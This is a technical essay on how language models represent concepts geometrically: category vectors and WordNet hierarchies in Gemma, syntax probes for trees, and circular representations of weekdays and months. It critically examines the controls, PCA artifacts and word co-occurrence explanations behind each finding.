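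Whether two concepts look like opposites also depends on the origin. If joy is at (1, 0) and sadness is at (0, 1), they are perpendicular when measured from (0, 0), but their cosine is −1 when measured from the point halfway between them. Park and colleagues measure from the average of the whole vocabulary. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) measured from the average of 171 emotions, using vectors computed from the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vector for "sad" lowered the scores of "excited" and "excitement". Subtracting the average of two emotions would force them to be opposites, but with 171 vectors of equal length it only forces the average cosine between pairs to be −1/170. The contrast between sadness and excitement is therefore probably real, and a different origin could have hidden it.

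### Words left out of the fit

The same author conceded that the first version of the paper didn't have enough baselines, and the team added several. The most important one for categories uses WordNet, a database that sorts English words into nested groups by meaning. For each of the 593 noun categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, Park and colleagues fitted a category vector to 70 per cent of the words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it.

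For most categories, the left-out words had projections close to 1, and random words had projections close to 0. The procedure was then repeated with the unembedding vectors shuffled, so that each token had some other token's vector. This control removes only the link between words and vectors, and keeps the whitening, the number of dimensions and the size of every category. With the shuffled vectors, the left-out words had projections close to 0. Results were similar for verb categories and for LLaMA-3-8B.

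Whitening and high dimension produce the polytope on their own, but they don't account for the projection of unseen members. That projection means the vectors for animal words have something in common, which a vector fitted to some of them can detect in the rest. Whitening doesn't create this shared structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports similar structure in Gemma's unembedding vectors with and without whitening, and traces it to which words appear together in text.

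A projection near 1 doesn't mean that the words have much in common, though. Suppose any two members of a category have the cosine s, and the category vector is simply the average of n training words. If the members are otherwise unrelated and equally long, a new member's expected projection is

s / (s + (1 − s)/n).

| Cosine between members | 35 training words | 350 training words |
|---|---|---|
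| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Members of a large category can be almost perpendicular to one another and still have projections close to 1, because averaging cancels what is specific to each word. The projections are therefore good evidence that the members share a component, but not that they cluster tightly at the corner of a polytope.

The left-out words may also be less new than they seem, because Park and colleagues added plurals and capitalised forms to their lists, so "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" can all be members. If the split treats each form separately, a left-out form of a word with four forms has a 97 per cent chance of having at least one other form in the training set. Shuffling can't separate the two explanations, because it destroys the similarity between these forms along with everything else. Keeping all forms of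 a word on the same side of the split would separate them.

An intervention in the same study provides less new evidence than it appears to. Adding the vector from plant to animal raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But log odds at the last layer are linear in the activation, so the experiment only remeasures the words' projections. The team had also fitted these particular vectors to all the words, including the ones they tested.

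### Clusters in evenly spaced numbers

Park and colleagues took their categories from a dictionary. Many other studies let an algorithm find the categories, which removes the protection that left-out words give. A common choice is k-means, which always divides the points into k groups, chosen to minimize the sum of squared distances between each point and its group's average.

The best division of the numbers 1 to 9 into three clusters is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, with averages of 2, 5 and 8. The squared distances from the overall average of 5 add up to 60, and the squared distances from each number to its cluster's average add up to 6. The three clusters therefore account for 90 per cent of the variance, even though the numbers are evenly spaced.

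Testing the clusters on new data doesn't reveal the mistake. If we assign 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 8.5 to the nearest of the same three averages, the clusters still account for 86 per cent of the variance, because any number between 1 and 9 is close to one of those averages. The WordNet test was different because "otter" was already classified as an animal before anyone looked at its vector, so the vector could have turned out to be in the wrong place. A fairer check for the clusters is to run the same algorithm on data with the same overall spread but no gaps, and see whether the real data score better.

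## Hierarchy as orthogonality: nested word sets, shuffled controls and co-occurrence

Categories also nest, as every mammal is an animal and every animal is an organism. A polytope with one corner per category doesn't express this nesting. Park and colleagues proposed that a language model represents a category as the vector for the next broader category plus a vector perpendicular to it, and they found these right angles throughout WordNet's nouns in Gemma-2B. But averages of random vectors form the same right angles whenever one category's word list contains the other's, so the finding depends on controls that rule out this explanation.

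### A perpendicular step down

In its simplest form, the claim is

ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal),

where ℓ gives a category's vector and ⊥ means "is perpendicular to", measured after whitening. The reason is functional. An ideal vector for "animal" doesn't favour one animal over another, and Park and colleagues prove that the step ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal) changes exactly the balance between mammals and other animals. If the step weren't perpendicular to ℓ(animal), adding ℓ(animal) would disturb that balance.

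Three more right angles follow. The vector for animal is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for two of animal's child categories, such as bird and mammal. The difference between animal and plant is perpendicular to the difference between bird and mammal. Successive steps down the tree, such as from organism to animal and from animal to mammal, are perpendicular too.

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma's vectors, which only approximate the ideal ones. For each WordNet category and its parent, they computed the cosine between ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent) and ℓ(parent). The cosines were close to 0.

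### Nested lists form right angles by themselves

Suppose a vocabulary contains three words with the vectors a, b and c, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Call all three words the parent category and the first word the child, and represent each category by the average of its words. The parent is (a + b + c)/3 and the child is a. The dot product of the child with the parent is 1/3, and so is the dot product of the parent with itself. Therefore

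(child − parent) · parent = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The result is the same whatever the words mean. It also holds for a parent with n words and a child with any number of them, because both products equal 1/n. But it depends on taking averages. If the parent were the sum a + b + c instead, the result would be 1 − 3 = −2.

Park and colleagues give a similar derivation for random vectors. Their child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Their fitted category vectors are similar to averages, as they note, but not exactly equal to them. They also define a hierarchy as one word list containing another, so in every pair they test, the parent's list includes all the child's words.

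The cosines can centre on zero even when the words aren't perpendicular. If each of the parent's words belongs to exactly one child, the parent's vector is the average of the children's vectors, weighted by word count. The weighted average of (child − parent) · parent is therefore exactly 0 for any vectors. Individual children can still deviate from 0, but a positive value for one requires a negative value for another.

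### A random parent and a shuffled vocabulary

Park and colleagues used two controls to rule out trivial explanations. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine was then far from 0, so they concluded that high dimension alone doesn't explain the right angles.

Lee and colleagues object that this contrast is nearly trivial, because it mostly reflects the random parent's vector having nonzero length. Suppose two unrelated vectors p and c are perpendicular and have the same length L. The dot product of c − p with p is −L², and the lengths of c − p and p are √2 L and L, so the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. Two unrelated categories should therefore give a value far from 0 in any high-dimensional space, with or without a hierarchy, because subtracting p from an unrelated vector always leaves a component pointing away from p.

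The other control shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens. With complete word lists, the shuffled vectors also gave cosines near 0, as nesting predicts. Park and colleagues then randomly sampled 70 per cent of each category's words separately, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, while the shuffled ones gave about −0.2. They call −0.2 "highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space" and conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

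Partial overlap between the samples predicts a value of this size. Park and colleagues don't calculate it, but it follows from the same arithmetic as before. Let the words be perpendicular and equally long, let q be the share of words sampled, and let f be the child's share of the parent's words. On average, the cosine is

−(1 − q) / √(1/f + 1 − 2q).

| Child's share of the parent's words | All words sampled | 70 per cent sampled |
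|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0 | −0.10 |
| 25 per cent | 0 | −0.16 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | −0.24 |
| 90 per cent | 0 | −0.36 |

The shuffled control gives a cosine of −0.2, which is about ten times the typical magnitude for independent random vectors in 2,048 dimensions (0.02). It is this large because the two vectors are averages over overlapping lists and one has been subtracted from the other. The shuffled value therefore reflects how the samples overlap, not any property of language.

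### What the real vectors add

The difference between the real and the shuffled vectors still needs an explanation. The step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent exactly when

ℓ(child) · ℓ(parent) / ‖ℓ(parent)‖² = 1.

If ℓ(child) is the average of the child's words, the left side is the average projection of those words onto the parent's vector. Park and colleagues measured this quantity when they tested category vectors on left-out words. About 70 per cent of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's, and the other 30 per cent were not used to estimate the parent's vector. With shuffled vectors, the shared words project to 1 and the others to 0, so the average is 0.7 and the cosine is negative. With real vectors, new animal words also project to nearly 1, so the average stays near 1 and the cosine near 0.

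The right angles in the split samples therefore mostly repeat the finding that category vectors generalise to left-out words. They also show that a category vector usually fits its subcategories about equally well. If a vector fit animal words in general but fit birds much better than fish, the cosines for bird and fish would have opposite signs, whereas the values for most categories are near 0. For Park and colleagues' fitted vectors, the equivalence is only approximate.

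Comparing siblings is a better test of whether the vectors reflect the tree. If word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a child with half its parent's words has a cosine of √0.5, or 0.71, with the parent, whatever the words mean. Two siblings with no words in common have a cosine of 0. In Gemma, categories close together in WordNet had similar vectors, including siblings such as mammal and bird. After shuffling, parents and children were still similar but siblings were not, so neither nesting nor high dimension can explain the siblings' similarity in the real model.

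The right angles also disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the unembedding vectors without whitening them. They take this as support for the causal inner product. But whitening also makes the word vectors more nearly perpendicular and more similar in length. Under those conditions, any nested word lists give right angles, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

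### An intervention computed from the same vectors

Three interventions tested the functional prediction, including Park and colleagues' intervention with the vector from plant to animal. Each added the difference between the vectors for two parent categories, scaled to length 1, to the final activation. The table shows the average change in log odds and its standard deviation, first between words from the two parent categories, then between words from two categories further down the hierarchy.

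| Added vector | Change between the parents | Lower categories | Change between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

All three results use only the projections of words that the team had used in the fit, so large changes in the second column are easy to get. If Gemma's whitened vectors all had their typical length of 45 and were exactly perpendicular to each other, two arbitrary lists of 150 words each would produce a change of 45 × √(2/150), or about 5.

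The averages in the last column are close to 0, but the theory requires every pair of words to keep its relative odds. A standard deviation of 1.22 means the odds between one mammal and one reptile often change by a factor of three or more. Whitening gives the difference between two random words a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, along any vector of length 1. Individual mammals and reptiles therefore differ along the plant-to-animal vector almost as much as random words do.

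### A tree from word counts

The similarity between siblings could come from the training text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that words close together in WordNet appear together more often, and that this is enough to produce the geometry. They counted pairs of nouns in English Wikipedia and computed, for nouns i and j,

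M = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two nouns near each other and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be if they were unrelated. M is 0 for unrelated nouns and positive for nouns that attract each other. On average, it fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between the nouns in a simplified WordNet tree, following 1.967e^(−1.235d). Each extra step reduces M to 29 per cent of its previous value.

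Word embeddings such as word2vec approximately take their coordinates from the leading principal components of this table. If M depends only on distance in the tree, the tree's symmetry determines those components. For example, a tree of seven nouns might have "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". Swapping "bird" and "fish" leaves every distance in the tree unchanged, and so does swapping the whole plant and animal branches. Nava and Wyart prove that the components can then be chosen so that each is one of two kinds. Some give the same value to all nouns at the same depth, and the others give opposite signs to the two branches below one noun.

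They also prove that contrasts higher in the tree appear in earlier principal components. The matrix that determines the contrast below "animal" is a corner of the matrix for the contrast below "organism", and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't reduce its largest eigenvalue, which here measures how far a component spreads the nouns out. With the fitted curve, the contrasts between "bird" and "fish" and between "flower" and "tree" each have an eigenvalue of M(0) − M(2) = 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, while the contrast between the plant and animal branches has one of 2.71. So although the method isn't designed to find a tree, its principal components separate plants from animals first and make the finer splits later.

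Nava and Wyart tested this on trees of 15 nouns sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting noun. They measured how much the leading components of the real vectors overlapped with the predicted ones. Both word2vec-style embeddings and Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than vectors shuffled across the whole vocabulary. They also matched it better than in a stricter control that shuffled the same 15 vectors within the tree. This control preserves all the similarities among the 15 vectors, so the match must depend on which noun has which vector. The result also held for smaller trees and for a different decay curve.

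### Right angles without a language model

The same theory reproduces the right angles that Park and colleagues found. Nava and Wyart built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve and the WordNet distances, without using a language model, and applied the same estimator with separate 70 per cent samples. Even without noise, the step from parent to child was close to perpendicular to the parent, but not exactly so. Words left out of the samples also projected onto their category's vector more than random words did. The artificial vectors showed the same overall pattern as Gemma's, with a wider spread.

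The comparison with random parents is as weak in this experiment as in the original, because any unrelated vectors would fail it. The left-out words and the matching components are better evidence, and together they make a good case that the hierarchy in Gemma's unembedding vectors is inherited structure and therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for reasoning about categories.

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful to the model "but is not driven by" its function. Their experiments show that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the organisation, but they don't rule out function as a cause. A language model is trained to predict words, which includes learning which words go together, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Later layers could still use a hierarchy that arose from word counts.

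The theory is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proofs cover regular trees, in which all nouns at a given depth have the same number of children, but WordNet is irregular. Nava and Wyart left out nouns too ambiguous to assign to one place in the tree, so the theory doesn't explain how a model uses context to tell a river bank from a savings bank. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B, another small open-weight model, than in the unembedding vectors. The inputs for those layers were single words such as "Cat", which may not bring out much of what the layers normally represent.

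*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies these inner layers directly. It notes that Park and colleagues' method handles only single-token concepts, which excludes facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. It instead looks for linear maps between activations. Nava and Wyart summarise the result as showing that a linear map can predict a general concept's representation from that of a more specific one. This is a weaker claim than perpendicularity, since a linear map can rotate and stretch vectors in many ways.

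### Probes that always return a tree

Sentences have trees too. In a dependency tree, each word hangs from the word it depends on, so in "the old dog barked" both "the" and "old" hang from "dog", which hangs from "barked". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether such trees are present in the activations of ELMo and BERT. Their structural probe learns a matrix B so that the squared distance between two transformed activations,

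‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

matches the number of steps between words i and j in the tree. To turn the distances into a tree, the researchers computed the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They scored it by the percentage of correct connections.

Squaring the distances matters because ordinary distances cannot fit some trees exactly. Suppose three words are each connected directly to a fourth, so that each is one step from the fourth and two steps from the other two. With ordinary distances, the fourth word would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of the others, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, the fourth word can be at the origin and the others at the ends of three perpendicular vectors of length 1. In general, any tree fits exactly if each connection has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to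 all the others, and each word's vector is the sum of the connection vectors between it and the root. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words is then the number of connections separating them. Park and colleagues predict the same arrangement of perpendicular steps for categories.

A minimum spanning tree exists for any set of distances, even random ones, so the output is always a tree and only its accuracy can be evidence. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) notes that the order of the distances is enough to recover the tree. Two probes with very different distances can therefore return the same tree, and a perfect tree doesn't confirm that the squared distances are right. Hewitt and Manning also reported the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, but it too depends only on their order.

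Connecting each word to the next one gets 48.9 per cent of connections right. A layer with random weights on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors reached 59.8 per cent, and the trained layer of the same type reached 77.0 per cent. The random layer therefore achieved about two fifths of the trained layer's improvement over word order. Hewitt and Manning found that the random layer's trees mostly differed from a simple chain in minor ways. The 17-point gap between the two layers is reasonable evidence that training made grammatical structure easier to read from the activations.

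### Curved space

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* that flat space might be the wrong choice for trees. The number of branches in a tree can double at every level, but the volume of a ball in flat space grows more slowly with its radius. In hyperbolic space, which curves like a saddle at every point, volume grows exponentially with radius, so a large tree fits into few dimensions. Their probe maps activations into a hyperbolic ball and fits the squared hyperbolic distances between words to the number of steps between them in the tree. The table gives the percentage of correct connections for the flat and hyperbolic probes.

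| Input to the probe | Flat | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Word order only | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| Random layer above those vectors | 59.8 | not reported |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The hyperbolic probe did better on trained activations, especially for long sentences, but no better on the two baselines without context. Chen and colleagues infer that it is more sensitive to grammar without itself being a better parser. The missing result for the random layer weakens this inference, because a random layer gives the probe information about neighbouring words and the two baselines do not. If the hyperbolic probe had also gained four points on the random layer, its gain on BERT would reveal little about BERT.

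One of their own experiments makes this a real possibility. They added a trainable GRU to both probes, which let them combine information from neighbouring words. On ELMo's context-free vectors, the score rose from 20.1 to 68.4 per cent for the flat probe and from 19.3 to 74.1 per cent for the hyperbolic one. Both probes had learned to parse, and the hyperbolic one parsed better. This advantage didn't appear on ELMo's contextual layer, where both scored about 87 per cent.

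Chen and colleagues found that one curved probe fits BERT's representation of grammar better than one flat probe, but they don't claim that the representation itself is hyperbolic. Other curved probes might fit equally well. When they varied the curvature, they got the best results near −1, and scores fell to those of the flat probe as the curvature approached 0. This is useful evidence that the curvature accounts for the gain, but it concerns how well the probe fits, not whether the network uses the distances.

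### Nonsense sentences

A probe can also exploit meaning. In "the dog chased the ball", anyone who knows that dogs chase things can guess which words belong together without analysing the grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this cue by replacing many of the words in test sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical type, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". This left the syntax trees unchanged, so probes trained on normal text should have done equally well if they relied only on grammar.

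All three models did worse without familiar words. The researchers scored the structural probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most common connections for a sentence of that length. The lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 for BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. GPT-2's correlation was 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 for simply connecting neighbouring words. A second probe, trained to predict connections instead of distances, lost 15.4 percentage points on average across the three models. Its score with BERT was still 20.4 points above the best baseline, so a good deal of structure remained readable without familiar words.

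Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's test shows that a high score on normal sentences overstates how much grammar a probe has isolated. They don't conclude that the models lack grammar. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may have learned to rely on meaning because meaning was available, and a probe trained on nonsense might recover grammar from the same activations. Invented words are also unlike anything in the models' training text, which could disturb the activations.

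They also point out how little of a sentence's grammar these trees contain. Five words can form only 125 trees if the connections have no direction or label, and some are far more common than others. With directions and the 36 standard labels, there are more than a billion. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) makes the related criticism that squared distances aren't designed to capture a connection's type and direction as well as its presence. In "dog bites man", the distances are the same whether "dog" is the subject or the object.

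### Assumed trees in recent methods

Researchers still use the structural probe on current language models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a 64-dimensional probe on every layer and compares the probe's distance between chosen words across constructions, such as bare and infinitival ones. This is a more demanding use of the probe than scoring trees, because the probe's distances always yield a spanning tree, while the distance between two particular words can be larger, smaller or the same in the second construction.

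Other methods build the hierarchy in from the start. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) classify images through a layer of named concepts, so a user can see which concepts led to a decision and correct them. Each concept has a cone in hyperbolic space, and an image activates the concept if it falls inside the cone. When a user switches off "animal", the method also switches off concepts whose vectors lie inside the animal cone, such as "dog". On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the method reached 72.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.5 per cent for a flat method on the same network.

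The gain is a practical reason to use a tree. It isn't evidence that networks in general organise concepts as trees, because the underlying network had been trained to place specific concepts inside the cones of general ones. Agreement with WordNet wouldn't be independent confirmation either, because Uyterlinde and colleagues used 10,000 WordNet pairs to set the cut-off for deciding which concepts are descendants. They describe the activations as "hierarchically consistent by construction". That consistency is useful in a tool for correcting decisions, but it can't serve as a test of the hierarchy.

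## Circles: weekdays, months and PCA

Weekdays and months repeat, so a closed loop suits them better than a straight direction or a tree. Language models arrange both in circles, but a plot of a circle is weak evidence by itself. Fitting activations to calendar labels can produce one, PCA can produce something close to one from data that merely change gradually, and word counts can produce one without a language model. Even a model that has a circle may do calendar arithmetic some other way.

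### A search for features that need two dimensions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that no single direction can represent. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if it splits into simpler parts that are either independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates aren't independent, because the horizontal one narrows the vertical one to two values, and they are usually active together, because both are nonzero at most points.

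The search has three steps:

1. Take the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned for one layer, and group those with high cosine similarity. An SAE covers a ring with many similar directions, which should end up in the same group.
2. Rebuild each activation from one group's directions alone.
3. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations and score how strongly they resist both kinds of split. The scores come from planes formed by neighbouring components, such as the second and third.

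In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this produced 1,000 groups. The weekday group ranked 9th, the group for years of the twentieth century 15th and the month group 28th. In all three, the values lay in order around a circle. Combining the scores differently moved the months down to 105th. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Mistral 7B, a larger open-weight model, also had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues couldn't say why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind.

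High scores don't distinguish a ring from a set of separate categories, because the tests cover only planes. If the seven weekdays were single points, all equally far apart, they would span six dimensions. A hyperplane could then pass through six of the seven points, which would reveal that the feature splits. But on a plane, a line can usually pass through only two of the seven, as with a regular heptagon.

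The calendar order is much better evidence. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven days can be arranged around a circle in 6!/2 = 360 orders. If all were equally likely, an unsupervised plot would show the calendar order one time in 360. For twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million. Engels and colleagues picked the clearest plane from a handful, which makes a chance match slightly more likely, but chance can't plausibly explain the order of the months.

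### Fitting a circle to labels

This argument fails if the fit uses the labels. Averaging the activations for each weekday gives seven points in a space with thousands of dimensions. These points almost always form a simplex, so a linear map with an offset can send each one to any position, including the corners of a regular heptagon in any of the 360 possible orders. A perfect fit to the calendar order is therefore no evidence of a circle, since the same activations fit the order Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday just as well.

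For their later experiments, Engels and colleagues used a supervised fit of this kind, which they call a circular probe. They first reduced the activations to five principal components to avoid overfitting. This doesn't help much with weekdays, because the differences between seven averages span six dimensions. If the five components describe only those differences, a circle with the days in random order still fits with an average R² of 5/6, or 0.83. For months the average is 5/11, or 0.45, so a good fit is stronger evidence.

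Testing the probe on new prompts about the same seven days doesn't solve the problem, because a new activation for Monday lands close to the old ones. The test has to include values left out of the probe's training data. With enough distinct values, a circular fit can fail. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) fitted circular probes to the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999, with the last digit setting the position on the circle. On test data, the probe identified the last digit 84 per cent of the time in a model trained to add nine-digit numbers, but only 11 per cent of the time in a model trained to add three-digit numbers, which is about the same as guessing.

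### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

Even without labels, PCA tends to turn gradual change into waves. In a random walk through a space with very many dimensions, each step goes in a new random direction, so two positions are similar to the extent that they share earlier steps. Nothing about the walk repeats, but if it is long, its first principal component follows half a cosine wave from start to finish (cos u, with u running from 0 to 180 degrees). The second follows a full wave (cos 2u), the third one and a half waves, and so on. The first two components account for about 61 and 15 per cent of the variance.

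Since cos 2u = 2 cos² u − 1, the second component is a quadratic function of the first, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola, known as a horseshoe or arch. Other pairs of components give more complex Lissajous curves (plots of one wave against another). Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein described these curves for random walks in 2018. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as a reason for care in applying PCA to a model's path through training.

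Neuroscientists have run into the same problem in recordings of brain activity. Maxwell Shinn called the waves phantom oscillations and showed that they arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, write that nearly everything in the world changes smoothly, so plots of high-variance components will often have shapes that seem meaningful. They add that jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotations, has produced apparent rotations from data that contain none.

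In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves account for more variance. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, used this pattern to defend a helix they had found in a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. They argue first that the network still predicts well when they keep only the leading components. This is weak evidence, because a phantom wave also captures much of the variance, and keeping it could preserve much of the performance. Their other argument, that the leading components separate even from odd numbers of protons, is better. A pattern that alternates at every step is the fastest wave possible, so it would have come last if smoothness had produced the components.

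The ends of a horseshoe can curl towards each other until it resembles a circle. The difference matters for months, which could form either a ring or a line from January to December.

### A calendar in the word counts

Suppose the similarity between two months is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance. Distance is measured the shorter way around the year, so December is one month from January. Each row of the similarity table is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table a circulant matrix. The principal components of any circulant matrix are waves.

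Number the months from 0 to 11, let c(d) be the similarity at distance d, and multiply the table by the wave cos(30°·j), where j is the month. In the result for month i, the months d places later and d places earlier together contribute

c(d) [cos(30°(i + d)) + cos(30°(i − d))] = 2c(d) cos(30°d) cos(30°i).

Adding up all the distances gives the original wave, cos(30°i), multiplied by

λ = c(0) + 2c(1) cos 30° + 2c(2) cos 60° + … + 2c(5) cos 150° + c(6) cos 180°,

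which is 1.98 in this example. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the table, and λ measures the variance along it. The sine wave sin(30°i) has the same λ. These are the two leading components, and since they have equal variance, month i lies at (cos 30°i, sin 30°i) up to a common scale, which is a perfect circle. The waves that go around twice a year have a λ of only 0.98.

If we instead count December as eleven months from January, the table is no longer circulant. With the same halving rule, the first two components are as follows.

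| | Ring | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first component | 22% | 24% |
| Variance along the second component | 22% | 18% |
| Angle between the first and last items, seen from the centre | 30° | 88° |

The line covers about three quarters of a circle, so a viewer who expects a circle could easily mistake it for one. The best check is whether the first and last values are as close together as other neighbouring values.

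Karkada and colleagues counted how often months appear near each other in English Wikipedia and found the ring pattern. The excess of these co-occurrences over chance depends mainly on the gap between the two months and falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows. They used a fitted curve to correctly predict the circles in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B. They left "May" out of the PCA for the word embeddings because the word is also a verb. Gemma separates the two meanings when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, and the distortion from the double meaning fades from layer to layer.

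Counts for the years 1700 to 2020 also decay as the gap between years grows, but years don't wrap around as months do, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve instead of a loop. The word embeddings follow this curve closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia covers the wars so heavily that the counts there no longer depend only on the gap between years. Because the theory predicts both the loop for months and the open curve for years, it is more convincing than one that explains only circles.

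### Removing the counts between months

If the circle comes from counts of month pairs, we might expect it to disappear without them. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the count for each pair of months to the value it would have if the two were unrelated, leaving every other count alone. Their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but the experiment was milder, because a sentence that mentioned December, January and skiing still linked both months to skiing.

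In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, again with May left out. This is because many words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite, so the calendar can be recovered from the months' relations to other words. The more seasonal words there are, the more strongly the yearly waves stand out in the full table, and altering 144 of its 625 million entries barely affects them. When Karkada and colleagues used only the months and ten seasonal words, the circle was restored. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore the order.

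Deleting the most obvious statistic is therefore a poor test of whether a structure is inherited, because other word counts may account for a circle that survives. The proof of robustness also applies only when the number of dimensions is limited, because embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the altered counts too.

According to Karkada and colleagues, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) also finds cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia, and shows that non-linear autoencoders trained on such data learn circles by approximately performing PCA. Su-Chan Park's *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) derives the link between symmetry and waves for physical systems on a regular grid, so the link isn't specific to language.

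*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* repeated the analysis of months on a much smaller corpus of 17 million words. Replacing each count with the average for its gap preserved most of the pattern (R² = 0.87). The first four components of the embeddings matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. The shuffled score is well above zero because the comparison rotates the prediction to fit as closely as possible.

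The same study also covers symmetries that a ring doesn't have. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords occur together depends mostly on their musical relation, which stays the same when both are moved up by the same interval or turned upside down. From this symmetry, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords. Embeddings built from the chorales matched that prediction with a cosine of 0.98. For ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, the cosine was 0.91. But that prediction used similarities between ChordBERT's own activations instead of chord counts, so the match shows that the activations have the symmetry, not that the counts produced it.

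The predicted shape for stars and other celestial objects is a sphere with finer waves on top, and five of the seven language models examined had it. In embeddings trained on four astronomy books, the average cosine with the objects' true positions in the sky was only 0.55, though the books contain just 131,000 tokens.

### Moving a day around the circle

A network could learn the calendar circle from text without ever using it. GPT-2 is a clear example, because it has circles for both weekdays and months but can't do the arithmetic. When Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, it answered 8 of 49 correctly, and guessing would give 7. On similar questions about months, it answered 10 of 144 correctly, and guessing would give 12.

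Larger models can answer these questions. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. To test whether these models depend on the circle, Engels and colleagues used the circular probe to find the circle's plane in the activation for the word "Monday". They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. They then measured how far the model's output shifted from the original answer toward the answer for the new day.

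In the early layers, the circular intervention worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five principal components, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because the circular intervention also erased any other trace of the original day. None of the baselines used a circle with the days in a scrambled order, which would have shown how much the calendar order contributes.

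A plane found without labels gives better evidence. Engels and colleagues took the weekday plane from their SAE groups for Mistral's eighth layer and repeated the intervention. Seven points already in a plane can't be rearranged into any order we like, so the fit no longer guarantees a circle. The original answer's score minus the new answer's averaged −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the supervised probe (more negative is more successful). When they applied both to the sixth layer without refitting, the SAE plane scored −2.32 and the supervised probe 0.03. Apparently the supervised fit depended on details of the eighth layer, while the SAE plane was more stable.

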